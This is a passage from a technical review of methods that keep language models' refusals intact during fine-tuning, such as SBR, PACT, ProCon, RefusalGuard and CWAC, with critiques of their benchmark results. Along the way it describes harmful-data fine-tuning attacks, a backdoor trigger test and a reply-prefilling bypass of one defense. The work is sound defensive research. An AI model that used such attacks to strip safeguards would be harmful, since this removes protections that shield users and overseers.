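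RMCT also has an optional penalty on drift in a single behavior, which holds that behavior's rate on the clean prompt at its value in the initial model. Imran and colleagues left it off because they saw little risk of drift in their sycophancy test, but a developer could use such a term to keep the refusal rate on a set of anchor prompts steady during other training. It would interfere less with new learning than matching whole distributions or hidden states, but it would not directly protect refusals on prompts outside the anchor set.

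## Matching late layers on harmful prompts: SBR and RepAnchor

A developer who wants to preserve refusals can measure drift on requests that the model should refuse. *Safety Anchor* (Lu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) does this with eight prompts in its main experiments and as few as one in a further test. Its method, Safety Bottleneck Regularization (SBR), matches the hidden state from which the model predicts the first token of its reply to each prompt.

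SBR is for a company that fine-tunes its own model on data from customers. The company cannot see the data, and a customer may have mixed in examples of compliance with harmful requests. But the company can choose its own anchor prompts, such as a request for help with making a bomb. Before training, it runs the aligned model on $K$ anchor prompts and stores the last layer's hidden state at the last token of each one. Training then minimizes

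$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \lVert h(x_k;\theta) - h(x_k;\theta_0) \rVert_2^2,$$

where $h(x_k;\theta)$ is that hidden state for anchor prompt $x_k$. The trainer needs only the stored vectors, so the reference model does not have to stay in memory. With eight anchor prompts, the penalty adds about 7% to the cost of training.

### The argument from the unembedding layer

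Lu and colleagues argue that earlier defenses constrain the network where it has too many ways to produce the same harmful answer. With billions of weights, training can satisfy a limit on weight changes or average drift and still restore the harmful behavior. At the unembedding, the logit of token $v$ is $w_v^\top h$, where $h$ is the final hidden state and the vector $w_v$ is frozen, so training can make the model open with "Sure" instead of "I" only by changing $h$.

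This is correct for the first token of a reply to an anchor prompt, by the earlier bound on outputs when the last hidden state stays fixed. The bound does not cover later tokens or other prompts. *Safety Anchor* claims in its plain-language summary that SBR keeps a model safe no matter how its internal settings change, which is much more than the loss guarantees.

Preserving the first token seems to be enough in practice, probably because the harmful examples show the model how to continue a compliant answer. They contain few refusals, so the model's tendency to follow "I" with "cannot" may survive almost unchanged. An attacker who supplies the opening words of the reply would bypass the matched state altogether. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that SBR does not directly defend against jailbreaks during use.

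### Results with 10% harmful data

The main experiments fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with rank-16 LoRA on four tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), sorting news by topic (AGNEWS), solving school math problems (GSM8K) and following general instructions (AlpacaEval). Each training set had 1,000 examples (700 for AlpacaEval), 10% of them harmful. Training ran for 20 passes through the data with $\lambda = 50$. The harmful score is the percentage of replies to 1,000 new harmful requests that a moderation model classified as harmful.

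| Method | What it constrains | Harmful score | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | nothing | 70.70 | 78.07 |
| Vaccine | sensitivity to shifts in the embeddings | 62.53 | 73.34 |
| Booster | harmful gradient directions | 62.33 | 73.66 |
| Lisa | distance between weights | 52.45 | 73.50 |
| DeepAlign | probabilities of the first few answer tokens | 25.10 | 76.04 |
| SBR | last hidden state on harmful prompts | 5.68 | 78.17 |

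SBR has by far the lowest harmful score and learns the tasks as well as undefended training does. DeepAlign's lower task score comes mostly from AlpacaEval, where it won 33.6% of comparisons, compared with 43.9% for undefended training. That test has only 105 prompts. On GSM8K, DeepAlign scored 88.0%, more than any other method in the table.

SBR remained effective when Lu and colleagues varied the attack. On SST-2, its harmful score stayed between 4.1 and 8.2 as the harmful share of the data rose from 5% to 30%, while DeepAlign's rose from 21.5 to 33.3. SBR's harmful score averaged 6.1 on Qwen2.5-7B and 7.3 on Gemma 1.1 7B. SBR also worked against a backdoor, in which the model behaves harmfully only when a prompt contains a hidden trigger. With the trigger present, the harmful score was 65.7 with no defense, 16.9 with DeepAlign and 4.7 with SBR.

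All the harmful material, including the attacker's examples, the test requests and the pool of anchor prompts, came from one dataset, BeaverTails. Lu and colleagues kept the three sets separate, but requests from another source would have been a harder test. Neither score measures whether the model began to refuse harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. Such refusals were the main drawback of output training in the consistency experiments.

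The penalty's strength is hard to interpret because the printed loss sums the squared differences over 4,096 numbers, while the text calls it a mean squared error, which would be 4,096 times smaller. If the code takes the mean, SBR's results give some indirect support to the suspicion that the LDIFS test against emergent misalignment used too weak a penalty. SBR protected too little at $\lambda \le 5$ and worked well from 10 to 100, whereas the LDIFS sweep stopped at 1. However, the two penalties cover different layers and prompts.

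### The layer or the prompts?

SBR has a 19-point advantage over DeepAlign, but the methods differ in both target and prompts. DeepAlign constrains output probabilities on the customer's examples, while SBR constrains a hidden state on the company's own harmful prompts. The result therefore does not show that hidden states are a better target than outputs. The natural control would apply a KL penalty to the same eight prompts at the same position, but *Safety Anchor* does not include this among its baselines or ablations.

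An ablation that moved the penalty to other layers shows that using harmful prompts is not enough on its own. The harmful score was 76.8 with the penalty at layer 2 and 55.9 at layer 30, and it stayed above 50 at every intermediate layer tested. At layer 32, the last, it dropped to 5.8. Part of the difference could come from scale, because hidden states usually have larger norms at deeper layers and the paper does not say whether $\lambda$ was adjusted for each layer. But the most likely explanation is that a penalty at layer 30 does not constrain the weights of the two layers above it. Those layers can also draw on earlier tokens in the prompt, whose hidden states SBR does not match.

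In the ablation, a target close to the output worked better, which is little evidence that matching internal states in particular helps. Matching the final state is nearly the same as matching the output on the first answer token, so a KL penalty on that token might have worked too.

One anchor prompt worked about as well as eight. With a single random prompt, the harmful score on SST-2 fell from 67.8 to about 6. The test requests covered many subjects that the prompt did not mention, so the computation the penalty protected must have been useful for refusing most of them. This is good evidence for a shared refusal mechanism, on which the case for matching hidden states depends. But that case is weakened because a shared mechanism would also help output matching, since a KL penalty on one refusal would protect the weights behind the others.

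Lu and colleagues explain the result by the geometry of the hidden states. In the original model, the final hidden states of 100 unseen harmful requests had an average squared distance of 2.5 from the final hidden state of a prompt about making a bomb, compared with 6.8 for 100 harmless inputs. But the harmless inputs came from SST-2, where the model has to label a film review. The final state before a reply largely determines the reply's first token, so the harmful requests may cluster simply because their replies all begin with "I". Harmless questions in the same style as the harmful ones would have made a better comparison.

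They also attribute SBR's low interference with harmless tasks to refusal directions being nearly orthogonal to the directions those tasks use. Ponkshe and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, found the opposite in five Llama and Qwen models. The subspaces that strengthened safe behavior also strengthened useful behavior, and prompts with different safety implications activated overlapping representations. SBR may have interfered so little because it constrains only one position in each of eight prompts.

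SBR might still beat KL on the same prompts, because KL barely penalizes changes to a confident refusal. Suppose the log-odds of complying are −12 on the anchor prompt and −6 on another harmful request, and fine-tuning raises both by 8. The KL divergence on the anchor prompt is only about 0.02, but the model now complies with the other request 88% of the time. As before, a squared distance on the logits would also penalize this change.

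*Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses a loss close to the missing control. The loss is the KL divergence from the frozen aligned model, averaged over a separate set of alignment data. The paper argues that ordinary training on refusals teaches only the chosen words, while the frozen model's full distribution also contains information about the alternatives.

### Output penalties aimed at refusal words

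Two methods from 2026 stay with outputs but constrain only the words in which models tend to refuse. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, find these words by comparing an aligned model with the version from before its alignment. The aligned model answers a set of harmful questions, and both models then process its answers. Each vocabulary token $v$ gets the score

$$d(v) = \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\left[p_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) - p_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})\right],$$

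where $y_{<t}$ is the answer up to position $t$. The method, PACT, keeps the 50 tokens with the highest scores. The top ten include "I", "cannot" and "provide", but also a comma and "or".

Raising the logits of these 50 tokens during generation cut attack success from 33.5% to 0.5%, while raising those of random tokens had almost no effect. Blocking the 50 tokens raised attack success only to 41.5%, which suggests that the model could usually avoid a harmful answer without them, although Wang and colleagues conclude that safety depends strongly on them. The test also seems to have used the model from before alignment, since the aligned model started at 3% on the same benchmark.

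At every answer position in the customer's data, PACT computes a KL penalty over the 50 safety tokens. It weights the reference's probabilities by $d(v)$ but not the trained model's, so the penalty is usually above zero even before training. So besides keeping the model close to the reference, PACT pushes it to favor the highest-scoring refusal words over the other safety tokens, which may help explain why the model can end up safer than the reference.

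The next table shows the effect of adding PACT's components one at a time. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on AGNEWS with 10% harmful data and measured attack success on three benchmarks.

| Penalty | Task accuracy | StrongREJECT | JailbreakBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.9 | 83.7 | 52.0 | 95.0 |
| KL over the whole vocabulary | 89.3 | 36.7 | 35.0 | 73.0 |
| KL over 50 tokens | 88.5 | 25.9 | 28.0 | 69.0 |
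| + weights from $d(v)$ | 89.2 | 18.9 | 23.5 | 51.5 |
| + reference without the prompt | 88.7 | 6.7 | 5.5 | 10.5 |
| + weaker correction later in the answer | 89.1 | 5.8 | 9.0 | 13.5 |

In PACT, choosing the right tokens helped, but correcting the reference's predictions helped much more. On a harmful example, the reference's input includes a compliant answer written by the attacker, and after a few words of it the reference itself may predict more compliance. Matching its outputs then preserves the wrong behavior. PACT blends in another prediction, which the reference makes from the answer so far without the question. The influence of the harmful answer doesn't fully explain why this helps, since the added prediction is also based on that answer. SBR avoids the problem by taking its target at the end of the prompt, before any answer begins.

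The blend is less selective than Wang and colleagues suggest. They set the share given to the prediction made without the question by passing a number between −1 and 1 through a sigmoid function, so early in an answer that share is always between 27% and 73%, even on harmless examples.

On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, fine-tuned on GSM8K with 10% harmful data, PACT reduced HarmBench attack success from 87.0% to zero, below the original model's 9.5%. Task accuracy was 75.8%, compared with 75.6% for undefended training. An output penalty can therefore also protect refusals very well when its targets are good. These figures can't be used to rank PACT against SBR, because the PACT experiments used five times as many harmful examples, about twelve times as many updates, and different tests and judges. Both studies apparently tested the same first-token constraint, under the names DeepAlign and Constrained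 SFT. After training on GSM8K, its harmful score was 20.7 in the SBR study, but its HarmBench attack success was 78.5% in the PACT study.

*Guardrails in Logit Space* (Bach and Tran, 2026) uses an even smaller set of words: "I", "cannot" and "can't". Its safety token regularization (STR) penalizes the squared change in these tokens' logits at every position of the training data. Since a logit is $w_v^\top h$, the penalty for one token is $(w_v^\top \delta h)^2$, where $\delta h$ is the drift in the rescaled last hidden state. STR therefore matches the hidden state along one direction per token and does not constrain the other directions.

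Penalizing drift in one direction was often enough to prevent most of the increase in harmful responses. Rank-16 LoRA training on Alpaca's ordinary instructions raised the harmful response rate of Llama 2 7B Chat from zero to 23.7%, but only to 2.9% with a penalty on "I" alone. For a Llama 3 model of similar size, the rates were 13.8% without the penalty and 3.1% with it. If drift in a single direction accounts for this much of the lost safety, matching all 4,096 numbers in the hidden state may restrict the model more than necessary.

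STR also did well when Bach and Tran trained on only 100 harmful examples. The harmful response rate of the Llama 3 model was 47.3% without the penalty and 4.0% with "I" and "cannot" constrained. But that dataset contains no useful task, so a penalty that stopped the model from learning would score equally well. Bach and Tran also generally used a larger $\lambda$ for risky datasets than for harmless ones. A company that cannot inspect its customers' data would have to choose one value for both, and so give up some safety or some learning.

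### Harmfulness can rise while drift stays constant

Two stress tests in *Safety Anchor* form part of the case for a narrow target. In one, the harmful score rose from 12 to 59 while hidden-state drift stayed near 35. In the other, it rose from 8 to 73 while the distance from the reference weights stayed near 0.9. Training on a harmless task produced more drift by both measures.

The size of the drift was therefore a poor guide to safety, because two models equally far from the reference can have changed in completely different ways. In the toy network, too, the hidden-state penalty was larger for a harmless re-encoding than for the loss of a refusal.

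A drift of 35 leaves room for harmful changes, but a tighter limit might not. The results therefore don't prove that constraining overall representation drift is insufficient for safety, although Lu and colleagues say they do. SBR itself limits the size of the drift at the one position and layer where a small movement matters most. Another option is to penalize movement only along directions related to safety.

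### SAFT and RepAnchor

Safety can also collapse while a model's activations look almost unchanged by CKA. *Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning* (ICML 2026) reports this after fine-tuning on entirely harmless data. Attack success rose from 4.5% before fine-tuning to 14% after training on medical data and 81% after training on finance data. Some existing defenses raised attack success further, including Vaccine, which perturbs the embeddings during training and reached 99% on medical data and 94% on finance data. The paper attributes this to Vaccine following the gradient of the task loss, which pushes the model toward harmful behavior when the data contain no harmful examples to learn from. EWC, the weighted penalty on weights, did slightly better than no defense, at 9.5% and 78.5%.

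Most of the damage occurred within the first 50 to 250 steps. It was concentrated in layers 28 to 32 for code and finance data and in layers 18 to 22 for medical data. Mean CKA with the original model still stayed above 0.988, which the paper takes as a sign that the failure lies in the outputs rather than the internal representation.

CKA is too insensitive to support that conclusion by itself. Let $X$ and $Y$ contain the two models' activations at one layer, with one row per prompt and the mean of each column subtracted. Linear CKA is then

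$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F\, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Directions in which the activations vary most dominate the result. Suppose they vary in two uncorrelated directions, and the one that carries the refusal signal has a tenth of the variance of the other. If fine-tuning erases that signal completely, CKA is still $1/\sqrt{1 + 0.1^2}$, or about 0.995. Averaging can hide even more. If the reported mean is over 32 layers, one layer could fall to 0.62 while the others stayed at 1.

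The proposed defense has two parts. SAFT, short for the paper's title, uses the KL divergence from the frozen aligned model. An inner loop searches for small perturbations that increase this divergence, so that training can make the model keep its old outputs even when perturbed. RepAnchor adds a squared-distance penalty on the hidden states of the most vulnerable layers, weighted by how much each layer's CKA has fallen. Together they brought attack success to 2.5% after training on code, 2.0% on finance and 4.0% on medical data, all below the original model's 4.5%. With the defense, the fine-tuned model also solved 78% of HumanEval coding problems on its first attempt, compared with 72% after undefended training.

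These are excellent results, but they do not show how much matching hidden states contributed, because the attack success rates are for both parts together. The paper's diagnosis suggests that the KL term produced most of the improvement, since KL most directly corrects failures in the outputs. RepAnchor might still help by protecting earlier layers, and combining it with KL would address the weakness that made SBR's penalty fail at intermediate layers. Separate runs of SAFT with and without RepAnchor would show how much RepAnchor adds.

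Weighting layers by CKA is also risky when CKA barely changes, because the weights may reflect noise. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) treats CKA drops of less than 0.035 in a model's early layers as noise, and the average drop in the SAFT experiments was under 0.012.

### The least drifted reward model was not the best

A larger drift can accompany better behavior, just as a small one can accompany a serious loss of safety. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) found this in reward models, which score a language model's answers so that further training can favor the better ones. They trained 8-billion-parameter models on preference labels from much smaller models, then tested them on datasets whose prompts, answers and standards differed from those in training.

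The ANCHOR method matches the last layer's hidden states on the answer's tokens to those of the model before this training. It averages the squared differences over tokens and dimensions, then sums over the two answers in each comparison. Hidden states are a natural choice because the starting model has not yet learned to give scores, so it has no useful output scores to match.

The table gives the improvement in accuracy over the small labeling model, in percentage points, for a Llama model trained on HelpSteer3. Anthropic Helpful and UltraFeedback are the unfamiliar datasets.

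| Method | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1.71 | 1.46 | 4.80 |
| Early stopping | 2.47 | 3.80 | 6.26 |
| Weight penalty (L2SP) | 2.69 | 4.16 | 9.03 |
| ANCHOR, middle layers | 2.14 | 4.42 | 8.22 |
| ANCHOR, last layer | 3.57 | 8.19 | 7.93 |

Matching the last layer gave the best overall balance, though the weight penalty did better on UltraFeedback. Matching middle layers produced slightly less accurate models in most of the other comparisons too, unlike in PODNet, where intermediate layers mattered most. The middle-layer version did not constrain the last layer, so these results do not show whether matching both would work better.

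Le and colleagues tried $\lambda$ at 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001. The weakest penalty gave the highest or tied-highest accuracy in all nine comparisons, although the strongest kept the model closest to its starting point as measured by CKA. The best model drifted moderately, but less than one trained without a penalty. An even weaker penalty might have done better, since the best value was the smallest they tried.

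Le and colleagues also tested whether ANCHOR had kept useful information or only a similar geometry. They froze the trained models and fitted a linear classifier to the hidden states, using correct HelpSteer3 labels. Compared with training without a penalty, ANCHOR raised the classifier's accuracy by 4.1 points on HelpSteer3, 4.9 on Anthropic Helpful and 0.9 on UltraFeedback.

Preserving the original features did not always help. A Qwen model trained on HelpSteer3 with ANCHOR was 2.6 points less accurate on Anthropic Helpful than the small model that had labeled its training data, and changing the penalty's strength or layer did not fix this. Much of the remaining error on unfamiliar datasets seems to come from differences between the datasets. ANCHOR's accuracy on unfamiliar datasets averaged 5.45 points below that of a model trained on the test dataset's own correct labels, and training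 on correct labels from the original dataset would still have left a gap of 5.22 points.

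## Matching only safety-related directions and features

Most drift in the residual stream has little to do with refusal, so several methods from 2025 and 2026 penalize it only along directions, or in features, that researchers have linked to refusal. The rest of the hidden state can adapt freely to the new task, but researchers have to find the right directions or features before training starts.

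### The refusal direction

The usual recipe needs a set of harmful prompts, $H$, and a set of harmless ones, $B$. Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, run both sets through the aligned model and subtract one average hidden state from the other:

$$r_l = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} h_l(x;\theta_0) - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} h_l(x;\theta_0),$$

where $h_l(x;\theta_0)$ is the hidden state at layer $l$ and the last token of prompt $x$. Dividing $r_l$ by its own length gives a unit vector $\bar r_l$, the refusal direction at that layer. Whatever the two sets share, such as the chat format, cancels in the subtraction. By Du and colleagues' account, Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that this direction helps cause refusals. Strengthening it in the hidden states makes a model refuse, and removing it makes the model comply.

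If fine-tuning moves a hidden state by $\delta h$, ordinary hidden-state matching penalizes it by $\lVert \delta h \rVert_2^2$, while a directional penalty is only $(\bar r_l^\top \delta h)^2$. With $D = 4{,}096$, the directional penalty constrains one component of the change per layer and token and leaves the other 4,095 free. Bach and Tran's penalty on refusal words was similar, but it took its directions from the unembedding and applied only to the last hidden state.

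In the toy network, both dangerous requests have the hidden state $(1, 3)$ and the question about dynamite has $(1, 0.5)$. The difference points along $h_2$, so the refusal direction is $(0, 1)$. On the dynamite question, the directional penalty for Change A is 0.16, the same as with full matching, but changes in $h_1$ are no longer penalized. The penalty for Changes B and C is still zero. A squared projection never exceeds the full squared distance, so any change with zero penalty under full matching on a set of prompts also has zero penalty under directional matching on them. Directional matching may interfere less with the new task, which would let the trainer use a larger $\lambda$.

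### ProCon

Du and colleagues' method, ProCon (short for "projection constraint"), keeps each hidden state's projection onto the refusal direction at its original value. It adds to the task loss $\alpha$ times

$$\mathbb{E}_x \sum_{l,t} \left| \bar r_l^\top \left( h_{l,t}(x;\theta) - h_{l,t}(x;\theta_0) \right) \right|,$$

where the sum covers every layer and every response token in the customer's own data. There are no separate anchor prompts. The direction comes from the last token of a prompt but the penalty applies to tokens of the reply, so ProCon assumes that the direction plays the same role in both places.

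They trained three chat models with rank-8 LoRA on 6,659 reasoning problems and 10,000 general instructions, for ten passes through the data. In each pair below, the first number is the attack success rate, averaged over two sets of plain harmful requests and four kinds of jailbreak. The second is accuracy on new reasoning problems.

| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
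| Original model | 6.1 / 41.6 | 5.7 / 73.6 | 18.9 / 63.4 |
| No penalty | 61.2 / 66.0 | 71.3 / 76.6 | 69.1 / 75.0 |
| Light penalty throughout | 28.8 / 66.2 | 62.7 / 76.4 | 36.3 / 74.8 |
| Strong penalty at the start only | 20.5 / 66.4 | 37.9 / 77.0 | 33.5 / 75.6 |
| 1,000 safety examples, no penalty | 35.3 / 66.8 | – | – |
| Safety examples and strong penalty at the start | 12.9 / 67.0 | 9.2 / 76.2 | 17.6 / 76.0 |

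ProCon reduced attack success on all three models with almost no loss of performance on the new task. The attack success rates come from searching responses for set phrases, but ratings by GPT-4o support them. On Llama 2, average harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5 was 3.33 with no penalty and 1.39 with a strong penalty at the start. All the test requests were harmful, so these results do not show whether the models also began to refuse harmless ones.

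This gives some support to the idea that matching hidden states can protect behavior the anchor prompts do not bring out, since the penalty measured drift on ordinary reasoning and conversation, yet it preserved many refusals. But the experiments did not include a run with a KL penalty on the same data, or one with a random direction in place of the refusal direction, so some of the benefit could come from slowing the early updates, whichever direction is used.

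Du and colleagues recomputed the refusal direction during training and found that it turned most in the first pass. They therefore applied a strong penalty ($\alpha$ of 1 or 2) for about 4 passes on the Llama models and 16 on Qwen2, then trained for the usual 10 passes without it. Keeping the strong penalty on throughout would have reduced accuracy on the new task.

The protection lasted through those ten unpenalized passes, whereas emergent misalignment returned soon after trainers removed a KL penalty. The data may explain the difference, because once a model has learned most of a harmless task, further training does little to change its refusals, while harmful examples keep reinforcing compliance. When Du and colleagues mixed 100 compliant answers to malicious requests into Llama 2's data, attack success after the early penalty was 39.8%. That was nearly twice the rate without those answers,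 but still well below the 67.1% with no penalty.

The safety examples account for an unknown part of the best results. Llama 2 is the only model on which Du and colleagues tested the examples without a defense, and there they cut attack success from 61.2% to 35.3%. On Llama 3, ProCon with these examples reached 9.2%, only slightly better than the 11.0% reached with the same examples by SWAT, a rival method that directs early learning to modules that affect safety less.

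Applying the light penalty to the last layer alone gave attack success rates of 48.3% on Llama 2, 69.7% on Llama 3 and 46.1% on Qwen2, all higher than when it was applied to every layer. This fits the earlier evidence for matching intermediate layers. However, ProCon sums its penalty over layers, so using every layer makes the total penalty much stronger at the same $\alpha$, and the paper does not report whether the comparison adjusted for this.

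### RefusalGuard

Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, draw on later evidence that several directions together produce refusals. They extract a small set of directions at each chosen layer and protect the whole subspace that these span. Their method builds on representation fine-tuning (ReFT), which freezes all of the model's weights and learns small edits to its hidden states. At a chosen layer, the state $h$ becomes $\tilde h = h + \Delta(h)$, where $\Delta$ is a learned low-rank map. If $P_l$ projects a vector onto the refusal subspace at layer $l$, the penalty is

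$$\sum_l \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\, \lVert P_l(\tilde h_{l,t} - h_{l,t}) \rVert_2^2,$$

averaged over the edited tokens of the fine-tuning data.

The penalty applies to each edit separately, so it does not exactly measure drift from the reference. At a later layer, $h$ already includes the effects of earlier edits, and the penalty compares it only with the newly edited state. An edit at layer 10 could therefore avoid that layer's refusal directions but still change the refusal signal at layer 15 through the layers in between, and the loss would not penalize that change. The advantage of this penalty is that the method never has to run the reference model.

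In the main test, an attack, Asif and Amiri fine-tuned each model on ten harmful examples, then sent it requests from three benchmarks. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B. In each pair, the first number is the attack success rate and the second is the percentage of replies rated at or near the maximum for harmfulness. Circuit Breaker diverts hidden states that lead to harmful replies, and RepBend pushes the states for safe and unsafe behavior apart.

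| Method | AdvBench | DirectHarm4 | JailbreakBench | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, no defense | 70.5 / 67.0 | 69.0 / 65.5 | 75.0 / 69.0 | 76.0 |
| Circuit Breaker | 23.0 / 34.0 | 21.5 / 32.5 | 27.0 / 36.0 | 73.0 |
| RepBend | 12.0 / 28.0 | 10.5 / 26.5 | 14.5 / 29.0 | 70.5 |
| RefusalGuard | 0.9 / 21.0 | 2.0 / 33.0 | 1.8 / 23.0 | 67.0 |

RefusalGuard has by far the lowest attack success, but its harmfulness ratings are hard to reconcile with that result. On DirectHarm4, the model supposedly refused 98% of requests, yet a third of its replies got one of the worst ratings. Perhaps many replies opened with a refusal and then gave the harmful content. By the ratings, RefusalGuard is the best method on AdvBench and JailbreakBench but does worse than RepBend on DirectHarm4. The results for Gemma 2 9B show the same pattern.

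Unpenalized ReFT also lost refusals during this attack, so freezing the weights alone does not explain the protection. The penalty came with noticeably lower accuracy on three tests of general ability, where RefusalGuard scored 6.5 to 9 points below LoRA on the Llama model and 6 to 10 points below it on Gemma. Asif and Amiri call this gap modest. The ten training examples contained no useful task, so the scores measure how capable the model remained, not how well it could learn something new.

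### The Safety-Direction Penalty

*Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* computes the direction from replies instead of prompts. The researchers paired each of 520 harmful requests with a standard refusal in one conversation and a compliant reply in another. They recorded the hidden state at the end of each conversation, then subtracted the average for the compliant conversations from the average for the refusals. The request is the same in both conversations, so this direction separates refusing from complying, whereas a direction computed from prompts may partly separate harmful topics from harmless ones.

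The distinction matters if a model can recognize a harmful request and still comply. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on 10,000 harmless reasoning examples. Afterward, the smaller model fulfilled 20.3% of harmful requests, up from 10.0%, and the larger fulfilled 25.3%, up from 13.3%. A linear classifier on the hidden states could still tell harmful from harmless requests with 98% accuracy. A second classifier, for predicting whether the model would refuse, did no better than always guessing the more common outcome. The paper concludes that the models still recognized harm but no longer acted on it. That conclusion is somewhat too strong, since the models still left roughly 75% to 80% of harmful requests unfulfilled, but the results suggest that preserving the recognition of harm may not be enough to preserve refusal.

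The Safety-Direction Penalty (SDP) is the squared displacement along the refusal-versus-compliance direction. The researchers first applied it to the layers where fine-tuning changed the hidden states much more on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, as measured by CKA. These were layers 20 to 26 of 36 in the 3B model and 15 to 19 of 28 in the 7B model. In some runs, layers outside these ranges then shifted to compensate, as expected from the analysis of intermediate layers, and the researchers extended the penalty to cover them.

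The paper reports that SDP restored safety in both models and preserved their scores on reasoning benchmarks. The scores may have held steady partly because the safety direction overlaps only slightly with a direction that separates correct from incorrect reasoning. After the activations were rescaled to even out their spread, the average cosine between the two directions was about 0.13 in magnitude. At that cosine, removing the safety component from a step along the reasoning direction would leave 99% of the step's length.

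The evidence fits the larger model better. In its selected layers, reasoning training moved the hidden states on harmful prompts an average of 7.08 away from refusal. In the 3B model, the shifts went in both directions across layers and averaged only 0.013, even though harmful replies doubled. The failure is also less general than the paper's title might suggest. Gemma 3 4B, Ministral 3 3B and a 14B Qwen2.5 model did not lose safety while keeping their reasoning ability, so the evidence that the penalty works comes from only two models in one family.

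### Sparse features and projected weights

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, combine a penalty on selected features with a restriction on the weights. Their method, Coupled Weight and Activation Constraints (CWAC), finds the features with a sparse autoencoder, as SAE-FD does. The autoencoder computes the features $z$ of a hidden state $h$ and a reconstruction $\hat h$:

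$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\left(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b)\right), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b.$$

TopK keeps the $K$ largest entries and sets the others to zero. Training makes $\hat h$ as close to $h$ as possible. Peng and colleagues used about 100 million tokens for this training, 70% of them from harmful prompts that the aligned model refuses. They selected the 100 features most closely tied to safety and stored their values on another set of harmful prompts. At every fine-tuning step, the model processes a batch of these prompts, and the loss penalizes squared changes in the 100 features from their stored values.

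The second part limits how the weights can change. Let $W$ be the output matrix of a multilayer perceptron, and let the columns of $X$ be the vectors it receives on harmful prompts. A weight change that satisfies $\Delta W X = 0$ leaves the matrix's outputs on those vectors unchanged. To find such changes, Peng and colleagues compute the eigenvectors of $XX^\top$ and keep those with eigenvalues near zero, which are directions in which the vectors have almost no component. They then project each gradient for $W$ onto these directions. The restriction applies only to the output matrices in intermediate layers, and all other weights train freely. It may also be looser than intended, because the AdamW optimizer rescales each entry of the projected gradient separately, which can move the update out of the permitted subspace.

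The main experiments updated all of the models' parameters on 5,000 harmless examples from SST-2, AGNEWS or GSM8K. On Llama-3-8B, the harmful score averaged over the three tasks was 66.03 with no defense and 9.77 with CWAC. Average task accuracy was 87.2% with no defense and 87.8% with CWAC. The strongest baseline had a harmful score of 17.64, but its accuracy was only 73.8%. CWAC's harmful score was 10.8 on Llama-2-7B, 10.1 on Gemma-2-9B and 24.2 on Mistral-7B. Its protection weakened at a higher learning rate. At $10^{-4}$, five times the default, the harmful score was 68 with CWAC and 80 with no defense.

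### Are both constraints necessary?

Peng and colleagues argue that constraining either weights or activations alone cannot preserve safety. They consider one layer that computes $y = f(Wh)$. For small changes,

$$\Delta y \approx f'(W_0 h_0) \odot (W_0\, \Delta h + \Delta W\, h_0),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. If $c$ is the largest absolute value in $f'(W_0 h_0)$, it follows that

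$$\lVert \Delta y \rVert \le c\left(\lVert W_0 \rVert\, \lVert \Delta h \rVert + \lVert \Delta W \rVert\, \lVert h_0 \rVert\right).$$

To make the right side small, both $\Delta h$ and $\Delta W$ must be small. They conclude that neither constraint is sufficient by itself.

This does not follow, because the right side is only an upper bound. Limiting both changes is enough to limit the drift in $y$, but $y$ can stay the same even when both changes are large. Suppose a layer multiplies one activation by one weight. If the weight falls from 2 to 1 and the activation rises from 1 to 2, the output is 2 both times, although the bound allows a change of 3.

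The case against constraining weights alone also wrongly assumes that $\Delta h$ can grow while the weights stay fixed. For a fixed prompt, $h$ depends only on the prompt and the weights of earlier layers, so it can change only if one of those weights does. However, many small weight changes can add up to a large change in activations, as Li and Hoiem suggested for image classifiers, which is a good reason to doubt loose limits on weights, or limits on only some of them. CWAC's weight restriction leaves most matrices free, so the vectors that reach a protected matrix can change. The feature penalty helps to prevent this.

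Peng and colleagues object that constraining activations alone leaves out inputs the penalty never measured. On a new request with activation $h'$, the penalty does not limit the size of the change $\Delta W h'$. They are right, and the stalking request that no anchor prompt resembles poses the same difficulty. CWAC does not remove it, because the projection protects the outputs on activations that resemble those in $X$ but does not limit how far the weights can move in other directions. A harmful request with unfamiliar activations could fall outside both constraints.

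An ablation tests the claim by experiment. The table gives harmful scores averaged over the three tasks.

| Constraint | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.2 | 52.2 | 64.8 | 48.7 |
| Weights only | 14.5 | 17.1 | 19.2 | 17.0 |
| Features only | 19.6 | 19.7 | 31.9 | 20.0 |
| Both | 12.8 | 10.9 | 23.8 | 10.1 |

Two of the averages here differ from those printed in the paper, which are 17.82 for the weight restriction on Llama-2 and 19.02 for the feature penalty on Llama-3. The printed averages do not match the paper's scores for the individual tasks.

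The weight restriction and the feature penalty each prevent most of the damage on their own, and the weight restriction does better on all four models. Combining them helps on three of the models. On Mistral, the fourth, the weight restriction alone has a lower harmful score than the combination on all three tasks, despite the paper's claim that neither part alone matches the full method on any model.

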